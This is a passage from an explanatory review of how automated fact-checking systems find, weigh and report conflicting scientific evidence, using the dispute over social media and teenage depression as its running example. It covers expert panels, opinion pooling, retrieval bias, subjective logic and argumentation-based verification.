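| Phone-free schools would help | Evidence is too limited and inconsistent | 93.6% |

Every rating is above 92 per cent because the experts rated the conclusions in the middle column. A system that paired the first column with the last would report that 93.7 per cent of experts think a minimum age of 16 would benefit teenagers, when they actually agreed that the evidence could not settle the question.

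In the first round, by contrast, more than 56 per cent of the experts expected the three policies at the bottom of the table to help. Two thirds thought that heavy use can cause social deprivation, and 17 per cent thought that claim was probably false. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch argue in After Babel that the search for near-unanimity weakened most of the claims, and that legislators should look at what most experts believed at the start. They have a point, although Capraro and colleagues warn that some of those first beliefs were not based on evidence. A fact-checker should store both results, one labelled as belief in the claim and the other as agreement about the evidence.

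An automated fact-checker should also store "don't know" answers, because a ratio of true to false answers leaves them out. Haidt and Rausch calculate that 21 of the 26 claims had at least five "probably true" answers for each "probably false" one, but half of the experts didn't know whether fragmented attention harms mental health.

### How the panel chose its experts

Capraro and colleagues did not define "expert". Some panel nominators suggested well-known researchers, while others searched Google Scholar for authors of relevant papers. The organisers also posted the first survey on specialist forums and asked early respondents to recommend others. According to After Babel, 288 people received the survey and 137 evaluated at least one claim.

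Several prominent sceptics, including Christopher Ferguson, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, are missing from the list of authors. The organisers invited all of them, and some may have answered anonymously. Arslan (2025), in *Consensus*, reports that at least two respected scholars stayed out or left because they didn't trust the process. Capraro and colleagues found some evidence that more critical experts were more likely to drop out. Losing critics probably distorts the agreement percentages more than the wording of the statements, because the review team used critical comments to revise the statements and most of the conclusions are already cautious.

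Arslan also questions how well the participants knew the evidence. In the first round, several experts said field studies had shown that social media increases visual comparison among girls, but the review of the evidence for that claim cited no such study. Arslan used a language model to look for similar gaps and found at least seven, but checked only this one by hand. The later rounds gave the panel a chance to correct such mistakes. Because the answers were anonymous, outsiders can't ask the experts which studies they had in mind.

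Consensus reports by official bodies can also draw on largely different evidence about the same subject. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports on teenagers and social media from the American Psychological Association, the US National Academies and the US Surgeon General's office. The Surgeon General's office called for policies to limit children's access further, while the National Academies cautioned against such measures. Together, the three reports cited 617 different academic papers, with less than 1 per cent overlap. Przybylski is a party to the wider dispute, and the reports differed greatly in length and purpose, which would reduce the overlap anyway. Even so, a fact-checker would be wrong to treat each report as a separate verdict on the same evidence.

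### Who counts as an expert

Defining experts narrowly keeps out people who don't know the evidence, but it can also select for people who already accept the claim in question. Researchers who devote a career to the harms of social media, for example, probably already thought them worth studying. Vickers and colleagues defend a broad definition partly for this reason. They say small groups of specialists can become echo chambers, and that people have used the idea of a "true expert" to exclude important voices. They surveyed scientists who had a relevant doctorate or equivalent qualification and a post at an academic institution, and recorded each scientist's broad field so that anyone could later separate the answers by field.

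Their definition would suit the depression claim badly, because they left out psychology departments to save time. Capraro's panel has a different imbalance, with 11.3 per cent of its members from business and management and 3.8 per cent from psychiatry. Neither choice is absurd, because the claim draws on psychiatry, statistics, economics and the study of media, and few people are expert in all four. A fact-checker could report the specialists' answers next to those of the wider group, so that readers can see any difference.

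### Extracting a divided field's opinion with language models

Surveys and panels are slow, and nobody has run one for most claims. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026), Cheng, He and colleagues tried to recover a field's opinions from its papers. They chose high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory cannot explain. Physicists have argued about the mechanism for decades.

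The team found 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,937. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine rival mechanisms. A language model, given 25 examples chosen by experts, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0, "not relevant", to 5, "fully supportive". In all, 5,446 papers received at least one score above zero. These papers supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each, so assigning each paper to only one mechanism would have lost much of the detail.

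The scores vary with the material and the period. One mechanism, in which vibrations of the crystal pair up electrons, dominated the early literature but lost support to several rivals after physicists discovered copper-based superconductors in the 1980s. Separate scores for each material and period are more useful to a fact-checker than a single percentage, because a claim about "superconductors" may be accepted for one material and contested for another.

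Cheng and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable by rewording the instructions and the abstracts, changing how much randomness the model used, and swapping the model. The ranking of the mechanisms mostly held, and the choice of model made the largest difference. But the test used only 50 random papers, of which about 15 would have had any score above zero at the rate found in the full set. All the models came from OpenAI, and agreement among models is in any case weak evidence that they are right. The team did not compare the scores with a survey of physicists, which would have been a much stronger test.

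The scale also has no value for opposition. It runs only from irrelevance to support, so a paper that disproves a mechanism may get the same zero as one that never mentions it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations or distinguish supportive citations from critical ones.

The team also produced a second set of results that gives more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques. A technique introduced 40 years ago gets about 14 per cent of the weight of a new one. For superconductivity in pure elements, this weighting shifted support away from crystal vibrations, the textbook explanation for metals such as lead. The team suggests that the shift may reveal emerging reinterpretations, but it could just as easily be a product of the weights. A fact-checker that used these weights might report a dispute where physicists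 have none.

### Why agreement is weak evidence when experts copy one another

Suppose an expert calls a claim true 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. If the claim starts at even odds, that expert's endorsement raises its probability to 80 per cent. Three such experts who judge the claim separately raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If two of them repeat the first expert's judgement, the probability stays at 80 per cent, although a survey would still show all three agreeing.

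When experts partly copy one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that if *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding thousands more would not raise the figure above two. Experts' errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because they may have read the same few studies or relied on the same flawed questionnaire.

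Agreement can still count as evidence when experts rely on one another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that someone who follows an expert's view adds support for it only if they would have been more likely to reject it had it been wrong. A physicist who accepts that a virus causes COVID-19 has probably relied on virologists, but may still know enough to notice if their methods were poor. In the Delphi method, experts see the group's draft conclusions before giving their final ratings, so those ratings are less independent than their first-round answers.

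In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which a consensus is likely to be true: the experts share standards and mean the same things by their terms, several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree have varied backgrounds. The consensus on human-caused warming fits these conditions well, with evidence from physics, temperature records and ancient ice. The claim that social media causes "behavioural addiction" fits the first two poorly, because Capraro's experts disputed the term and most of the evidence was correlational.

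Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a few dissenters can make a consensus more convincing, because some dissent is a sign that experts are thinking for themselves, whereas unanimity may mean that they are following one another. This doesn't make every dissenter credible, but it is a reason for a fact-checker not to round 97 per cent up to "all experts".

### Combining probabilities without losing the disagreement

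If experts give probabilities, a system can combine them into one number by opinion pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where each *p* is an expert's probability and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to about 0.67.

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.2 means odds of 0.25 to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds for two experts at 0.9 and one at 0.2 are the cube root of 9 × 9 × 0.25, about 2.73 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.73. This is higher than the average of the three probabilities because 0.9 is further from even odds than 0.2 is.

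Linear and logarithmic pools also respond differently to extreme answers and new evidence. If one expert answers 0, the linear pool falls by a limited amount, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0, or is undefined if another expert answers 1. Suppose every expert agrees that a new study triples the odds that the claim is true. The logarithmic pool rises to 0.89 whether the system updates each expert's probability before pooling or updates the pooled probability. The linear pool gives 0.79 if the system updates the experts first and 0.86 if it pools first. This consistency makes logarithmic pooling attractive for a system that updates its verdicts, as long as no expert can answer exactly 0 or 1.

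Both methods give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which makes sense if the experts have seen much the same evidence. If all three had started at even odds and seen entirely separate evidence, the system should multiply their odds, giving 20.25 to 1, or about 0.95. The same three opinions can therefore justify 0.67, 0.73 or 0.95, depending largely on how much evidence the experts share, which surveys rarely measure.

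A pooled probability does not show how much experts disagree, whichever pooling method is used. If all ten experts on one panel answer 0.5, while on another panel five answer 0.05 and five answer 0.95, linear and logarithmic pooling both return 0.5 for each panel. Everyone on the first panel is unsure, but the second is split between two groups that are each nearly certain, and one of those groups is badly wrong. Reporting "50 per cent" for the second panel would give a view that none of its members holds.

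A measure of spread would distinguish these two panels, but it can't represent the two thirds of Capraro's experts who said that the effect of social media depends on the context. The system should keep the number of experts who gave each answer, including "don't know" and "it depends", along with the exact question and how the organisers chose the panel. The counts also help prevent false balance, because they distinguish a panel split 97 to 3 from one split evenly.

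## How a system finds evidence on both sides of a claim

Without a survey of experts, an automated fact-checker has to detect disagreement from the studies it finds. It can miss that disagreement before it weighs any evidence if the claim is so broad that it mixes settled and disputed questions, the search favours one side, or the collection it searches contains only one side.

### Splitting the claim and fixing its scope

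*Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents* pooled 68 results from 24 studies of adolescents and young adults and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between social media risks and mental disorders, including suicidal behaviour. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.79 per cent of the variation in their results, so the average is a poor guide to whether three hours a day on social media makes a 13-year-old depressed.

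Before it searches, a system should specify the population, the amount and kind of social media use, the outcome and the period, because each can change the answer. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, the Melbourne study, estimated the greatest risks at ages 12 and 13. *Adolescent Social Media Use and Depression* found that addiction-like, passive and night-time use each predicted depression, but that active use and overall intensity of use did not. In *Time Out*, a review of measures other than hours spent, 13 studies linked addiction-like use to more depressive symptoms and two found no link. A system that groups all these results under "social media use" will report more conflict than there is.

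It also matters whether a study compares adolescents with each other or tracks changes within each one. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* found that adolescents who consistently used social media more than others were not consistently more depressed. It separately analysed whether a change in an adolescent's use came before a change in that adolescent's symptoms, which is closer to what a parent wants to know.

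With its scope fixed, the depression claim could become three narrower claims, each with a different verdict.

| Narrower claim | Evidence that could test it | What a search would find | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who use social media more report more depressive symptoms | Surveys at one point in time | A small correlation in many studies | Supported |
| Teenagers who use it for more than two hours a day have more symptoms in later years | Studies that follow the same people | Conflicting results from Melbourne and Sweden | Disputed |
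| Cutting down reduces symptoms in healthy teenagers | Randomised experiments on teenagers | No such experiments, according to the DSIT report | Insufficient evidence |

If the system does not split a claim into its parts, it can mark the whole claim as supported when the evidence supports only one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system that made this error.

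Splitting a claim into parts helps only if the system also finds separate evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. A language model that judged the claims whole had an F1 score of 0.564, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose to 0.627 when the model received each part with its own evidence and the correct label for that part. Without those labels it was 0.549, slightly worse than with no splitting, so the benefit depends on how well the system judges each part. On another dataset, repeating all the evidence after every part lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

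### Searching for the opposite claim

A search for "social media causes depression" tends to find pages that make that claim. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, therefore had a language model write a negated version of each claim and searched for both versions in Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research. Their system kept the sentences closest in meaning to each version, removed duplicates and gave the remaining sentences to a language model for a verdict.

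Tests of five models on four sets of claims included 60 comparisons between searching with and without the negated claim. Adding the negated claim raised accuracy in 44 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in one. The table gives examples of both increases and decreases.

| Claims | Source | Model | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy, claim and negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (science) | Google | Llama 70B | 55.0% | 60.7% |
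| SciFact (science) | PubMed | Llama 405B | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| PubHealth (health) | Google | Phi-4 | 49.2% | 51.7% |
| AVeriTeC (politics and society) | Wikipedia | Llama 405B | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| LIAR (politics) | PubMed | Llama 405B | 22.2% | 20.3% |

The paper also lists a fall from 43 to 23 per cent on SciFact, but the second set of figures is identical to a row for AVeriTeC and was probably copied by mistake. On SciFact, searching PubMed for the negation helped all five models by 0.4 to 2.4 points. On LIAR, it made all five slightly less accurate, probably because PubMed contains little about politics and the extra search added irrelevant sentences.

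The gains might have been larger with better negations. In one example, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" became "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both could be true. In another, "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" became a statement that 95 per cent is not, which means the same thing. For the depression claim, a system should search for at least three alternatives: that social media has no effect on depression, that it reduces depression, and that depression leads teenagers to use social media more.

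The system's filtering may also remove opposing evidence. As Biswas and Uzuner describe it, the step that removes duplicates discards any sentence that both searches return, instead of keeping one copy. A sentence that matches both versions of a claim may well be the most relevant one. The system then ranks the remaining sentences by similarity to the original claim, which could push opposing sentences back down the list.

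Searching several sources can show where they disagree. Biswas and Uzuner had the model give a separate verdict from each source, and measured disagreement by how much its confidence (the log-probability of its chosen label) varied between them. This measure can miss an outright conflict. If the model is 90 per cent confident in "supported" from PubMed and 90 per cent confident in "refuted" from Google, its confidence doesn't vary. Their charts capture such conflicts better because they group claims by whether all three sources led to the same verdict. A fact-checker should store those separate verdicts. Merging the sources hides them and doesn't reliably improve accuracy, since the merged evidence beat the best single source in only 10 of 20 comparisons.

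### Why a search can still favour one side

A negated query helps only if the negation changes the search results. Many systems search by embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers and finds texts whose numbers are close to the query's. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coverage Under Contradiction* by editing documents to support the opposite of what they had said. For example, they changed a sentence from saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to saying that it often stays high.

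When an edit changed less than 2 per cent of the text, keyword search scored the original above the edited version in 84 per cent of pairs. Two embedding searches did so in 58 and 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Keyword search doesn't interpret negation either, but it responds to changes in wording. An embedding search may return much the same papers for a claim and its opposite, so the system has to read each paper to determine which side it supports.

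The choice of search software can change which side seems larger. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) compared two retrieval systems on 279 scientific claims, with each returning 50 papers per claim. The older system found 34.4 per cent of the known supporting papers and 47.4 per cent of the contradicting ones, while the newer one found 75.8 and 67.8 per cent. If 50 papers supported a claim and 50 contradicted it, the older system would find about 17 for and 24 against at those rates, and the newer one about 38 for and 34 against. A fact-checker that counted papers would get opposite majorities from the two systems, although the literature is evenly split.

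The user's wording can also bias the search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events, giving them a small collection of documents to search. In some trials the user added a wrong guess and asked the model to check it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of trials in which the search returned any evidence against the guess fell by 55.5 percentage points as a result, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Three of Anthropic's models showed no detectable effect.

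A common remedy is to instruct the system to look for opposing evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) requires this search in the written guidance for its fact-checking agent. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a similar instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing documents more often. The test documents were typically under 20 words long and each question had one right answer, so the effects could be quite different with scientific papers. Developers should still test the instruction on their own model before relying on it.

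### From one document to the whole literature

Most tests of scientific fact-checking involve only one document, but in consensus verification a system has to decide which papers to read and when it has read enough. Ai and colleagues measured the difference with 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases, treating the curators' decision to accept or reject an entry as the field's consensus.

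On 406 of these claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the curators 60.3 per cent of the time when it was given one abstract that experts had used as a reference. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52.2 per cent. Extra papers don't help if they are the wrong ones. In both settings, the model answered "refute" too often because it found no explicit support in the little text it was given.

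Their own system, ProClaim, agreed with the curators on about 79 per cent of the same claims. It splits each claim into up to five parts and searches the literature for them. A smaller language model extracts relevant facts from each paper and labels them as supporting, refuting or neutral. ProClaim stores these facts in a file outside the main model's working memory, each with a link to its source, and uses the gaps in this record to plan the next search. A separate program, the stopping judge, scores the record from 0 to 1. The search ends when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

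The stored record improves the verdicts. On a sample of 200 claims, the model agreed with the curators 77 per cent of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70 per cent with the full text of the same papers where available, and 65 per cent with their abstracts. Because the record includes each fact's source and direction, a reader could also inspect the opposing evidence, whatever the verdict.

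The stopping judge is less suitable for disputed claims. Ai and colleagues wanted it to stop only when the evidence was clear and unanimous, but their training data counted relevant papers as conflicting only when equal numbers supported and refuted the claim. Three papers for and two against could therefore be treated as settled. An even split would make the system search again, but more searching cannot settle a real dispute and may only use up the remaining rounds.

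One of ProClaim's search tools also favours supporting evidence. It uses an academic search engine to find papers similar to those that contained a supporting fact, and steers away from papers that contained only refuting facts. The aim is to avoid irrelevant results, but this could hide one side of a disputed claim. Starting the search from papers on both sides would be a simple fix.

Ai and colleagues compared ProClaim with several other systems, including two general-purpose AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. All of them used Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. Newer models have since surpassed Sonnet 4.6.

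| Database | What the claims are about | Claims labelled support / refute | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | Signals between cells | 184 / 121 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| SIGNOR | Proteins that activate or inhibit others | 38 / 63 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| ExTRI | Proteins that switch genes on or off | 49 / 76 | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | Planets around particular stars | 55 / 47 | 66% | 55% | 57% |
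| NUBASE | Long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 77 / 8 | 52% | 22% | 19% |
| All | | 403 / 315 | 73% | 68% | 68% |

ProClaim's five-point lead is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 85 nuclear claims. Without them, the lead would be one to two points. ProClaim also uses considerably more computing power than the two agents.

The correct label for every claim is either "support" or "refute", so an answer of "uncertain" always counts as wrong. Ai and colleagues left out planets that the archive flags as controversial and nuclear states whose existence is uncertain. In ExTRI, they called a claim supported only if at least five papers agreed with it and none denied it. The results therefore measure how well a system recovers a settled consensus, but not whether it would recognise that the depression claim is disputed.

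### Searching further only when support is uncertain

Searching thoroughly for every claim takes a lot of computation. ProClaim's main model processed about 600,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per claim, depending on the database. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation because it starts from one document and searches the web only for the parts of a claim that the document leaves uncertain.

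A language model first splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words each. For each fact, the system selects the most relevant passage of the document, and a small checking model estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact. A fact counts as supported at 0.80 or above and as refuted at 0.25 or below. If the probability is in between, the system searches approved sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, adds what it finds to the passage and runs the check again. Another language model then combines the results into a verdict. If the web evidence conflicts with the original document, the system returns "not enough information".

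On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 score of 66.7 per cent. The score fell to 62.0 without the web search and to 60.3 without the splitting. The web search added only modest work because most facts never needed it.

The system doesn't search further when its starting document clearly supports one side, which is a serious weakness for disputed claims. Suppose the starting document is an abstract reporting that teenagers who used social media heavily became more depressed. The checking model might give the claim a score of 0.9, and the system would never look for the studies that found no effect. A low score is also ambiguous, since a passage may fail to support a fact without contradicting it. A fact-checker could avoid the first problem by always running at least one search for opposing evidence. It could save the longer searches for uncertain parts.

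Declining to choose a side when sources conflict is better than basing the verdict on the latest search result. But readers who see only "not enough information" won't know about the conflict. Vinod and Erk also tested the system on climate claims from the Climate-FEVER dataset, but they kept only those labelled as supported or refuted, which left out the disputed ones.

### How the choice of papers can create a consensus

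Even a balanced search cannot find views that are missing from the collection. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two customised versions of ChatGPT around papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative and fringe science. One used ten papers on gravitational waves and the other used ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and has no accepted theoretical explanation.

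Two physicists marked the answers out of ten, giving ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 and the customised versions roughly 0 to 2. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, one customised version said yes and added that this was the consistent view "across the literature". That literature was the ten papers, which disagreed with one another. One derived the constant from the packing of spheres, another from knots in space and a third from the mathematics of chaos. All ten claimed that some explanation exists, and the chatbot presented that claim as a scientific consensus.

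The chatbots' instructions also affected the answers. Collins and colleagues told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra, so the study can't show how much the papers alone would have changed the answers. But developers often tell fact-checking models to judge only from retrieved evidence, which likewise stops the models from using what they learned in training about the wider field.

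A fact-checker is unlikely to rely on viXra, but an ordinary collection can also leave out one side. A system that searched only psychiatry journals for the depression claim could miss work by economists and media researchers and report agreement where the wider field is divided. The system should therefore list the collections and search terms it used for each verdict. Checking the same claim against a second, independently chosen collection would show whether the apparent consensus depends on the first.

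## How conflicting evidence is weighed and combined

When a search finds studies on both sides of a claim, a fact-checker can either choose the stronger side or report both sides and the strength of each. Choosing one side makes sense when a source is mistaken or dishonest, as when a headline misreports a real study. It makes less sense for the depression claim, where the Melbourne and Swedish studies reached different results and nobody has shown that either is wrong.

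### Choosing the stronger side

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a system that resolves conflicts. They designed it for posts on X, where false claims often imitate reputable news sources. A language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and gives it four scores from 0 to 1:

- **Directness:** whether it addresses the claim's central point.
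- **Alignment:** whether it concerns the same people, places, dates and numbers.
- **Reliability:** how far to trust the source, judging by details such as its web address and other users' ratings.
- **Informativeness:** how much it says beyond repeating the claim.

CoVer averages the four scores to get a weight for each piece of evidence, then adds up the weights for and against the claim. It keeps the side with the larger total, or the refuting side if they tie, and discards the other side along with any evidence below a minimum quality. It then uses the model to judge whether the remaining evidence establishes the claim. If the model's verdict is "insufficient evidence", CoVer still returns "refuted". A claim judged "supported" goes through one more check, and becomes "refuted" if it fails.

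Zhang and colleagues chose these rules to avoid endorsing claims without good support. But "refuted" can then mean that the evidence contradicts the claim, that the two sides tied, or that there was too little evidence to decide.

The main test of CoVer uses posts on which X users had written opposing notes. With GPT-4o as its language model, CoVer labelled 86.0 per cent of posts correctly, compared with 82.8 per cent for Confact, a rival system that also gives the model ratings of each source's credibility and bias. But 81.5 per cent of the 33,686 posts in the dataset are labelled "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would do almost as well. CoVer correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of the refuted posts but only 31.4 per cent of the supported ones, while Confact correctly labelled 86.5 per cent of the refuted posts and 65.7 per cent of the supported ones. CoVer's percentages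 are consistent with a test sample of 200 posts, only 35 of them supported, and its lead over Confact in accuracy is not statistically significant.

CoVer did better on two sets of claims with opposing evidence on the web, scoring 88.4 and 89.4 per cent against 84.0 and 84.6 for the best rivals. About four in five of those claims are false, which again favours a system that leans towards "refuted". When Zhang and colleagues resolved ties as "supported" instead, performance rose by 4.19 points on the first of these sets and fell by 2.15 on another test. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule therefore determines a noticeable number of verdicts.

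The correct labels also come from X users' ratings of the notes, and many of the conflicts are not about evidence. In a sample that two researchers examined by hand, a third of the disagreements were about whether the post needed a note at all, since it might be satire, for example. Good results on this test therefore do not show that CoVer can settle a conflict between studies.

### A verdict that depends on one weak study

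Suppose a system finds six studies on whether more than two hours of social media a day leads to depression in teenagers. Three support the claim, with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 (2.10 in total), and three refute it, with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.35 (2.15 in total). Under CoVer's rule, the system keeps the side with the larger total, so it discards the three supporting studies and shows the reader the verdict "refuted" because of a difference of 0.05.

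The verdict depends on the weakest study, because without it the refuting side would have only 1.80. CoVer applies its minimum quality after choosing the winning side, so with a minimum of 0.5 it would discard that study after using it to reach the verdict. Small scoring errors could also change the verdict. If the model had rated one supporting study's directness 0.24 higher, that study's weight would have risen by 0.06 and the verdict would have been "supported".

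Adding weights also rewards quantity. Ten poor studies weighted 0.3 each would outweigh three excellent ones weighted 0.9 each, by 3.0 to 2.7. Ten news reports about a single study could also outweigh the three excellent studies, unless the system recognised that the reports shared a source.

### Separating conflict from ignorance

Subjective logic keeps the two sides apart. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, calculates them from the amount of evidence for the claim, *r*, and the amount against it, *s*:

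- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is the prior weight, which sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2020) gives 2 as the normal value. To turn the three numbers into a probability, Jøsang multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate and adds the result to the belief. The base rate is the probability the claim would have without any evidence.

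Jøsang gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Someone draws seven red balls and one black one, so for the claim that the next ball will be red, belief is 0.7, disbelief is 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of red is 0.8.

The table applies the same formulas to the six invented studies, using their total weights as *r* and *s*, and to three other cases.

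| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The six studies | 0.336 | 0.344 | 0.32 | 0.496 |
| Sixty studies with weights in the same proportions | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.494 |
| Only the three supporting studies | 0.512 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.756 |

The first three cases all have a probability close to 0.5, so a system that reported only the probability would make having no evidence look the same as a conflict between sixty studies. Opinion pooling loses the same information. The three numbers preserve it, because uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and falls to 0.045 with a great deal of evidence on both sides.

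*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) uses "vacuity" for a lack of evidence and "dissonance" for conflicting beliefs. With only two possible answers, dissonance is twice the smaller of belief and disbelief, so it is 0 with no evidence, about 0.67 for the six studies and 0.94 for the sixty. High vacuity points towards "insufficient evidence" as the verdict, and high dissonance towards "disputed".

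Using quality scores as amounts of evidence is a shortcut, though. Jøsang's formulas suit separate observations, such as balls drawn from an urn, and don't justify counting a study with a weight of 0.8 as 0.8 of a ball. The prior weight is also a choice. Raising it from 2 to 10 would raise the uncertainty for the six studies from 0.32 to 0.70 with the same evidence.

Poor evidence can also produce low uncertainty if there is enough of it. Sixty very poor studies with a weight of 0.1 each, evenly split, would give an uncertainty of 0.25, which is lower than the value for the six much better studies. A fact-checker would still need a separate rating of evidence certainty, such as a GRADE level.

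### Letting users contest the reasons

Argumentation-based verification shows why evidence conflicts, which three numbers alone cannot do. It records each reason for or against a claim separately, scores it, and calculates the verdict from the scored reasons. A user who disagrees can change a score or add a reason and see how that affects the verdict.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and score each from 0 to 1. In some versions, the model also wrote arguments for and against those arguments. A fixed formula then combined the scores. In one example, the system wrongly marked a claim as false because it had given a faulty argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

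The formula first combines the arguments on each side by subtracting each score from 1, multiplying the results together and subtracting the product from 1. For the six invented studies, this gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.976 for the supporting side and 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.65) = 0.9935 for the refuting side. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the formula then moves it towards the stronger side by half the difference, to about 0.491. The 2024 system counts anything above 0.5 as true and everything else as false, so it would call this claim false.

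Suppose a user points out that one of the two strongest refuting studies measured time spent on all screens, not just social media. The user lowers the study's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which raises the claim's score to about 0.504 and changes the verdict to "true". The user's correction is reasonable, but the new verdict is as fragile as the old one.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose final strength falls in a middle range. Any sensible range would include both 0.491 and 0.504, so the claim would stay uncertain after the correction. The verdict doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, because a claim with no arguments would stay at 0.5 and also be labelled uncertain. But the system can show the user the list of arguments, which makes the difference clear.

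This approach is less accurate in some tests. On claims from medical exams, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly, compared with 74 to 83 per cent for the four argument-based versions. Its advantage is that the displayed arguments determine the verdict, whereas an ordinary written justification may not. The formula also ensures that raising the score of a supporting argument never weakens the claim.

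That guarantee covers only the arithmetic. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend on the arguments being accurate and complete. Both of Freedman and colleagues' systems get their arguments from the language model rather than from a literature search, so a major study could be missing. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) applies the approach to retrieved web pages, which is closer to what a fact-checker needs.

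Users can also make a verdict worse. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) warns that they may supply misleading evidence, deliberately or not, and suggests limiting who can contribute. The stakes are higher in the system described in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), where a user's correction applies to every later case, whether an expert is fixing a misread study or a campaigner is introducing an error. None of these papers reports a test of whether ordinary users find real mistakes.

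### How models handle mixed medical evidence

Scores and formulas would matter less if a language model could read the studies and weigh them as experts do. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a given outcome. The model receives the studies the reviewers used and chooses one of five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

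Fact-checkers need a distinction like the one between the last two answers. "Insufficient data" means that the reviewers found no study, or too little data to analyse. "Uncertain effect" means that they analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion because the studies conflicted or were weak.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4 per cent. Overall, the models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible. They were also less accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

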